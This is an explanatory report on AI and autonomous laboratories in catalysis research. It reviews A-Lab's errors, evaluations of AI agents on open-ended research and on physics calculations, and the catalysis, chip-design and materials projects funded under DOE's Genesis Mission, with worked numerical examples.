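Leeman and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a new material should say how it is new and try to explain the data with known materials first. They also want researchers to consider disorder when predicting structures, measure composition as well as structure, and not rely on fit scores alone. A-Lab's developers agree that further instruments, such as electron microscopes and mass spectrometers, would help.

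Some later projects have used checks of this kind, though not necessarily in response to A-Lab. Sheng's group tested its platform on a compound that doesn't react, Angello's group tested molecules that its model rated poorly, and the Lila loop measured how much metal its catalysts had lost. These checks might not have revealed disorder in A-Lab's powders, which suggests that laboratories have to design checks around the mistakes their methods are likely to make.

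Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that A-Lab's approach seems to suit molecular compounds better than inorganic solids. When the composition of a molecule changes, its crystal structure usually changes in an obvious way. In an inorganic solid, one metal can replace another at random while the pattern stays almost the same. She thinks a knowledgeable person has to work out what was made until AI systems can handle such mixing.

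### AI agents on open-ended research

A-Lab's software predates today's AI agents, which can write their own analysis programs and search the literature for known materials. A 2026 test examined how well agents carry out whole research projects, but the projects were in AI rather than chemistry, so the test is only indirect evidence about catalysis.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in the data reaching a model. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

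They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had not expected this. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors.

The agents had trouble judging their results. They dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The researcher who graded it called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws during the project, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead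 of changing course. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts by the agents to hide or misrepresent data. The agents dropped attractive claims when later tests contradicted them, and one ran a comparison with a rival method that overturned its own main result.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software produced nearly all the same failures, so the first setup alone can't explain them. Newer models may do better.

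Agents have done much better at AI research when a program can score the results. Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones.

When a task has a score, an agent can try many changes and keep the ones that raise it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can't use this method to decide which hypotheses to consider, or to recognize when an approach has failed and it should start over.

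### Agents on well-defined calculations

Agents also do well when someone has already turned a question into a calculation. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write programs, got 49 right for an average of under $3 each, and Opus 5.5 got 46 right.

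Astra's score was lower at first because the physicists had marked several correct answers wrong. When they looked into those answers, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Chemists could therefore use an agent to check their calculations, as well as checking the agent's.

No model solved the remaining problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that produces it. This is an inverse problem, like working out a reaction mechanism from measured rates. One failure is weak evidence, particularly since the solution also involved a play on the question's wording. But inverse problems are hard, in chemistry as elsewhere, because different causes can produce the same data.

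Chandra and colleagues stress that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research. Before that, someone has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and find a version of the question that can be calculated. In their experience, agents aren't good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard. They didn't measure this, and other physicists may have had better results.

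### Calculation and judgement in a catalysis loop

Much of a catalysis loop consists of well-defined problems, such as converting a current into a Faradaic efficiency, calculating what a proposed mechanism predicts, or finding the conditions under which two rate laws differ most. Chemists can check the answers, and the physics results suggest that current agents would rarely get them wrong.

Deciding which mechanisms to consider is closer to the work in the open-ended projects, and so is noticing that the cause may lie outside the experiment's settings, as Angello's group did when it thought of changing the solvent. An agent can probably write a sensible first list of mechanisms, since the agents in the Kirgis test began with good hypotheses. Recognizing later that the list is inadequate is harder.

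Interpreting a measurement involves both calculation and judgement, which makes it easy to automate too much of it. Fitting a spectrum or a diffraction pattern is a calculation, but deciding that the best fit is the true structure requires judgement about what else could fit. ISAAC's rule that every verdict must cite its evidence wouldn't prevent A-Lab's mistake, because the software could have cited a real pattern and fit. To prevent it, the software would also have to list the known materials it had compared and explain why they fitted worse.

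Rejecting an explanation too early could be just as harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an additive raises a catalyst's selectivity by 5 percentage points and that measurements scatter by about the same amount. With three samples with the additive and three without, a standard statistical test would detect the effect less than a quarter of the time. An agent that treated a failure to detect the effect as proof that there was none would usually discard a correct explanation. Raising the chance of detection to about 80% would take 16 samples of each kind, or 32 measurements instead of six.

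## The other Genesis Mission projects: SLAC's eight partnerships and other catalysis awards

SLAC is involved in half of the 18 projects that DOE announced on 8 October 2026. It leads the catalysis project and is a partner in eight others led by national laboratories, universities and companies. SLAC says these include multi-year collaborations in quantum materials, microelectronics, biosciences and fusion energy. The multi-year collaborations must be Phase II projects, because Phase I lasts only nine months.

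### Which projects the eight may be

SLAC describes its partnerships by field, so matching them with named projects takes some inference. The clearest match is AXESS (Accelerating eXtreme Environment Specs-to-Silicon), a Phase II project to design custom chips faster. Fermilab, DOE's particle physics laboratory near Chicago, leads AXESS and a second October award, in quantum information science (Fermilab, 2026). In an earlier account of AXESS, Fermilab lists SLAC as a team member, along with the Oak Ridge, Berkeley and Sandia laboratories, several universities and Siemens. SLAC includes microelectronics among its new multi-year collaborations, so AXESS is almost certainly one of the eight.

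MOAT-Core, which Berkeley Lab leads, is a probable match. It is the Phase II continuation of the Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT), and Berkeley Lab lists SLAC among the seven laboratories in the original team. Berkeley Lab created Osprey, an AI agent platform that gives operators easier access to an accelerator's controls. The Department of Energy says eight facilities have already installed it through MOAT. Berkeley Lab says the team will use the new money to take its AI assistant to more facilities and extend it to accelerator design and digital twins, which are computer models that take in data from a real machine and predict how the machine will behave. SLAC doesn't list accelerators among its October fields, but its list isn't exhaustive.

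SLAC's share of the work in both projects probably follows from the X-ray sources it runs, which need accelerators that hold a steady beam and detectors with custom chips. Both also matter to catalysis. If the accelerator at SSRL fails, all 33 experimental stations lose their X-rays at once, and Beam Line 10-2's detectors have had trouble keeping up with its fastest scans.

SLAC's remaining partnerships can only be guessed from their research fields. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes a Phase II project in which Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital twin of SPARC, its fusion demonstration device. In two bioscience projects, the University of California San Diego plans to make the database of known RNA structures five times larger and train AI models on it, and the University of Washington will develop AI tools for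 designing enzymes. SLAC's X-ray and electron-microscope facilities can determine the structures of such molecules, so SLAC could contribute to either project, but that doesn't show that it is on either team.

Quantum materials is the hardest topic to match to an award. Fermilab tagged its October announcement with the name of SQMS, its centre for superconducting quantum materials and systems, so its quantum award is a candidate. Harvard leads a project on correcting errors in quantum computers, but that sounds more like computing than materials.

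### How AXESS would speed up chip design

Ordinary chips malfunction close to absolute zero or under strong radiation, so laboratories often design their own, which can take many months and sometimes years. Different experts choose the materials, transistors, circuits, architecture and algorithms in turn, mostly with slow, manual tools. A choice that looks good at one stage can cause problems at the next.

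Heat is a typical source of such trouble. The power that a digital circuit uses for switching is roughly

P = α C V² f

where V is the voltage, f the number of clock cycles per second, C the electrical capacitance of the circuit and α the share of it that switches in each cycle. A chip that controls a quantum computer may have to work at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), where refrigerators can remove very little heat. Lowering the voltage from 1.0 to 0.8 volts cuts the switching power by 36%. But transistors need a higher voltage to turn on when they are very cold, so the chip may now be too slow. If the next designer doubles the clock rate to compensate, the power ends up 28% higher than at the start, assuming the circuit still works at all.

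AXESS uses two types of AI to consider all the stages together. Large language models coordinate the work, automate manual steps and make high-level decisions. Smaller surrogate models, which do the same job as the surrogates in Bayesian optimization, predict a design's speed, power use and transistor performance. Fermilab says these models can evaluate millions of options within minutes and pick the most promising for the full design process.

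A hypothetical example shows why surrogates are necessary. Four stages with 40 options each allow 2.56 million designs. If a full simulation takes an hour, simulating them all one at a time would take about 292 years. A surrogate that takes a tenth of a millisecond per design would finish in about four minutes.

The design with the best prediction will usually turn out worse than predicted, though, because the search favours designs whose quality the surrogate has overestimated. Suppose the true quality of the designs varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 5. A design that the surrogate predicts to be 55 points above average will on average be only 44 points above. That is still very good, but the team has to run full simulations on a shortlist before committing to a design.

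The first proof of concept concerns chips that control quantum devices. Reading out a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, means deciding from a faint signal whether it is in state 0 or 1. This must be done quickly because state 1 decays. If state 1 lasts 100 microseconds on average, about 1% of qubits in that state decay during a one-microsecond readout and about 5% during a five-microsecond one. The team sped up the process of designing a readout algorithm, and the firmware that runs it on a reconfigurable chip, by a factor of about 500. It also developed more accurate models of transistors at 4 kelvin.

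The 500-fold figure applies to one phase of the work. If that phase took 10 weeks of a 26-week project, nearly eliminating it would leave 16 weeks, making the whole project only 1.6 times faster. Fermilab's goal is to cut the time from specification to fabrication from months to weeks. A shorter description on Fermilab's AI website gives the goal as "months to just minutes", which is plausible for comparing designs on a computer but not for all the work required before a factory can make the chip.

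A convincing success would be a chip that meets its specification at 4 kelvin, or after a large dose of radiation, without a second round of fabrication. The team would also need to compare the total design time, including checks, with the time experienced engineers take to design a similar chip. Redesigning one of its own earlier chips would be a weaker test, because the team would already have done much of the hard thinking.

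### Quantum materials and the problem of narrow wires

One project from the July round, AI-Driven Transport Optimization of Metallic and Interfacial Quantum Materials (ATOMIQ), uses AI to study quantum materials. This is a loose term for materials whose useful properties depend on quantum effects that simpler theories of electrons miss. Stanford leads the project, with Felipe Jornada as lead investigator and Tony Heinz, a professor at Stanford and SLAC, as a co-investigator. ATOMIQ isn't one of the eight October partnerships.

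It addresses a problem with electrical conductors, which work less well as they shrink. In a thick wire, electrons mostly scatter off vibrating atoms inside the metal. In a thin one, they also keep running into the surfaces. A standard approximation for a thin film is

ρ ≈ ρ₀ [1 + 3λ(1 − p)/(8d)]

Here ρ is the film's resistivity (its resistance corrected for size and shape), ρ₀ is the resistivity of the bulk metal, d is the film's thickness, and λ is the average distance an electron travels between collisions in the bulk metal. p is the share of electrons that bounce off the surface as if from a mirror, which don't add to the resistance. In copper at room temperature, λ is about 39 nanometres. If p is zero, the resistivity of a film 100 nanometres thick is 15% higher than that of bulk copper, and that of a film 10 nanometres thick is about 2.5 times the bulk value. At the same current, the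 heat produced rises in proportion to the resistivity.

The best metal for a thick wire is therefore not always the best for a thin one. Suppose metal A has a bulk resistivity of 2 units and a λ of 40 nanometres, while metal B has 4 units and 8 nanometres. At a thickness of 100 nanometres, A has the lower resistivity, at 2.3 units against 4.1. At 5 nanometres, B has the lower resistivity, at 6.4 units against 8.

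The ATOMIQ team will study materials only a few atoms wide, where this formula is unreliable. An electron there behaves as a wave that fills the whole channel, and the channel's resistance depends on the type of defect and the exact variations in shape. Researchers can calculate the resistance from quantum mechanics, but doing so for every combination of material, defect and shape would take too long. ATOMIQ will combine such physics modelling with AI and experiments. The AI could learn from a limited number of calculations and predict the rest, which would help the team choose which materials to make.

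The best result would be a material chosen in advance using the model that then conducted better than existing materials at the same width. The team would have to test many wires of each material, because tiny differences in fabrication matter so much at this scale. If the resistances of supposedly identical wires scatter by 20%, the team would need about 63 wires of each material for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. A model that explained why wires conduct poorly would also be valuable, even if the team found no better material within nine months.

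### SLAC's July awards

SLAC also leads a July project on recovering cobalt, nickel and manganese from used lithium-ion batteries. Current methods use large amounts of chemicals, create a lot of waste and involve much trial and error (Anderson, 2026, *SLAC to lead Genesis Mission AI project to recover critical metals*). Several AI agents with different specialities will draw on fields from biochemistry to geology to propose ways of separating the metals. SLAC and the University of Southern California will then test the proposals in the laboratory and feed the results back to the agents.

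The team plans several of these cycles in nine months and aims to recover the target metals at a purity of at least 80%. It will also compare its approach with conventional literature searches and recovery methods. The purity target and this comparison make the project easier to judge than many Phase I projects. But recyclers also care about how much of the metal is recovered, which purity doesn't measure. For example, if a process turned waste containing 100 grams of cobalt into 25 grams of product containing 20 grams of cobalt, it would reach 80% purity but recover only a fifth of the cobalt.

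Co-investigator Frank Abild-Pedersen co-directs SUNCAT, a catalysis centre that SLAC and Stanford run together. The project therefore gives some of SLAC's catalysis researchers experience with agents and repeated experiments, though the chemistry is different.

SLAC's ten July partnerships are all Phase I projects, in biotechnology, fusion, electronics and sensors, cosmology, particle physics and accelerator technology. Across both rounds, SLAC leads two projects and is a partner in 18, so it takes part in about one in 15 of the first year's awards. Its data are probably a large part of its appeal as a partner. Stanford (2026) says SLAC hosts two of the world's biggest producers of scientific data.

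### Caltech's search through 10 billion combinations

At least four other Genesis projects concern catalysts or the reactions they drive. The largest search is planned for Caltech's "AI-Enabled Electrochemical Refinery", which Theodor Agapie leads, according to the Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026). An electrochemical refinery would drive reactions with electric current, whereas conventional refineries rely mainly on heat. The project's partners are Berkeley Lab and Lila Sciences, the start-up behind the search for palladium catalysts.

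The team intends to search more than 10 billion combinations of conditions. Ten variables with ten settings each are enough to produce 10 billion. At the 240 samples a week that Lila managed in its palladium work, the team could test about 9,400 combinations in nine months, or roughly one in a million. "Search" must therefore mean that a model predicts results for all the combinations and picks a tiny fraction for testing.

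Such a search works well if similar conditions give similar results. It would probably miss a narrow optimum that depended on, say, a particular mixture of salts at a particular voltage. Knowing the mechanism could help, because the team would then know which variables interact and which it can ignore. If three of the ten variables didn't matter, the search space would shrink a thousandfold. SLAC's project instead aims to explain the mechanism.

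Lila says it has won three Phase I awards, each with a national laboratory or a leading research university. It also says its mission matches the Genesis Mission's in many ways. An award winner could be expected to say that, but Lila's palladium results do show that it can run large numbers of electrochemical tests.

### Penn State's alkanes

A Penn State project may be the closest to SLAC's in method. Brookhaven Lab, a partner, names Michael Janik as the principal investigator. Judging by its title, the project will use transient kinetics, spectroscopy and digital twins with AI agents to turn alkanes from American sources into more valuable chemicals.

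Alkanes, such as the ethane and propane in natural gas, are molecules of carbon and hydrogen with only single bonds. They are cheap but unreactive. Removing hydrogen from propane, for example, gives propylene, the starting material in the Flex-Cat experiments. But the product often reacts more readily than the alkane. If each step's rate is proportional to the amount of its starting material, and the product breaks down as fast as it forms from the alkane, the yield can't exceed 37% in a single pass. If the product breaks down ten times more slowly, the limit rises to 77%. Some of the unwanted material forms carbon deposits that cover the catalyst, so poor selectivity also shortens the catalyst's life.

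"Transient kinetics" means changing something suddenly, such as the gas supply, and following how the reaction responds. One example is the isotope switch that Medford and colleagues list, which can also show how much of the material on the surface is reacting. The old isotope keeps appearing in the product for an average time of

τ = N / r

where r is the reaction rate and N is the amount of material on the surface that is on its way to becoming product. Suppose two catalysts both make 10 micromoles of product per second, and the old isotope lingers for 2 seconds on one and 10 seconds on the other. The first then has 20 micromoles of reacting material on its surface and the second has 100. The first catalyst has fewer molecules at work, but each reacts five times as fast. A chemist would try to add more active sites to the first and make the existing ones faster on the second, although a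 steady measurement would show no difference between them.

Spectroscopy can then help identify those molecules. SLAC's team is also interested in mechanisms, and its X-ray instruments could follow the metal during such a switch. The main difference is that Penn State's project, judging by its title, would produce digital twins, which would predict how a particular process behaves, while SLAC wants to produce rules that carry over to other catalysts.

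### Buffalo's process conditions and UC Berkeley's molecules

The University at Buffalo's CLEAR-AI has more practical aims. Jiayu Peng, the principal investigator, wants to help researchers find promising catalysts and process conditions "more quickly, reliably and resource-efficiently" (University at Buffalo, 2026). The project is a proof of concept for AI agents in chemical manufacturing, and its methods could later extend to other kinds of electrosynthesis (making chemicals with electric current). The partners are Brookhaven, Oak Ridge, the University of Pennsylvania, Virginia Tech and the University of Virginia.

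The SLAC and Buffalo projects both have "closed-loop" in their titles, so they may face many of the same technical problems. But the Buffalo project could succeed just by reaching good conditions with fewer experiments. To succeed fully, the SLAC project would also have to learn why those conditions were good.

UC Berkeley leads "Hierarchical Multi-Modal AI for the Discovery of Regioselective Molecular Catalysts". A regioselective catalyst makes a reaction happen at one position on a molecule rather than another, as Flex-Cat's ligands did when they favoured the linear or the branched aldehyde. "Multi-modal" means the AI handles several types of data, which could include molecular structures, spectra and test results.

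Small differences in energy decide where a molecule reacts. If two routes start from the same material and differ only in their energy barriers, the ratio of the products is

ratio = exp(ΔE / RT)

where ΔE is the difference between the barriers. At 25 °C, a difference of 5.4 kilojoules per mole gives 90% of the favoured product, and 11.4 gives 99%. An error of 10 kilojoules per mole, which is typical for computed binding energies on metals, could therefore make a useless catalyst look excellent. Errors partly cancel when the two routes are similar, but an AI model for this problem will probably need measured selectivities as well as calculations. Selectivity is also quick to measure, which is an advantage over SLAC's project, where stability tests may take up much of the time.

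Berkeley Lab lists the UC Berkeley and SLAC projects under the national challenge on AI-driven autonomous laboratories, and Caltech's project under the one on advanced manufacturing. The data entries in the comparison below are partly inferred from the projects' titles and the teams' earlier work.

| Lead | Reaction | Main data | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAC | Not named; probably on solid surfaces | Probably X-ray measurements of working catalysts, with activity, selectivity and lifetime | Rules that explain all three properties |
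| Caltech | Electrochemical conversions | Probably many automated electrode tests | Good conditions among more than 10 billion combinations |
| Penn State | Turning alkanes into more valuable chemicals | Responses to sudden changes, and spectra | Digital twins of the process |
| Buffalo | Electrosynthesis | Probably results from successive rounds of tests | Faster choice of catalysts and process conditions |
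| UC Berkeley | Reactions at a chosen position on a molecule | Several types of data on molecular catalysts | New regioselective catalysts |

Of the five titles, only SLAC's mentions stability. The other teams may well measure it, but they can meet their stated goals without long tests.

The five teams may compete for Phase II money, but they also share partners. Brookhaven works with SLAC, Penn State and Buffalo, and Berkeley Lab works with SLAC, Caltech and UC Berkeley. DOE allows Phase I teams to merge for Phase II, so some could apply together. For instance, Caltech's rapid tests could find catalysts that behave unexpectedly, and SLAC could use X-rays to find out why. That would work only if both teams recorded their conditions in compatible formats.
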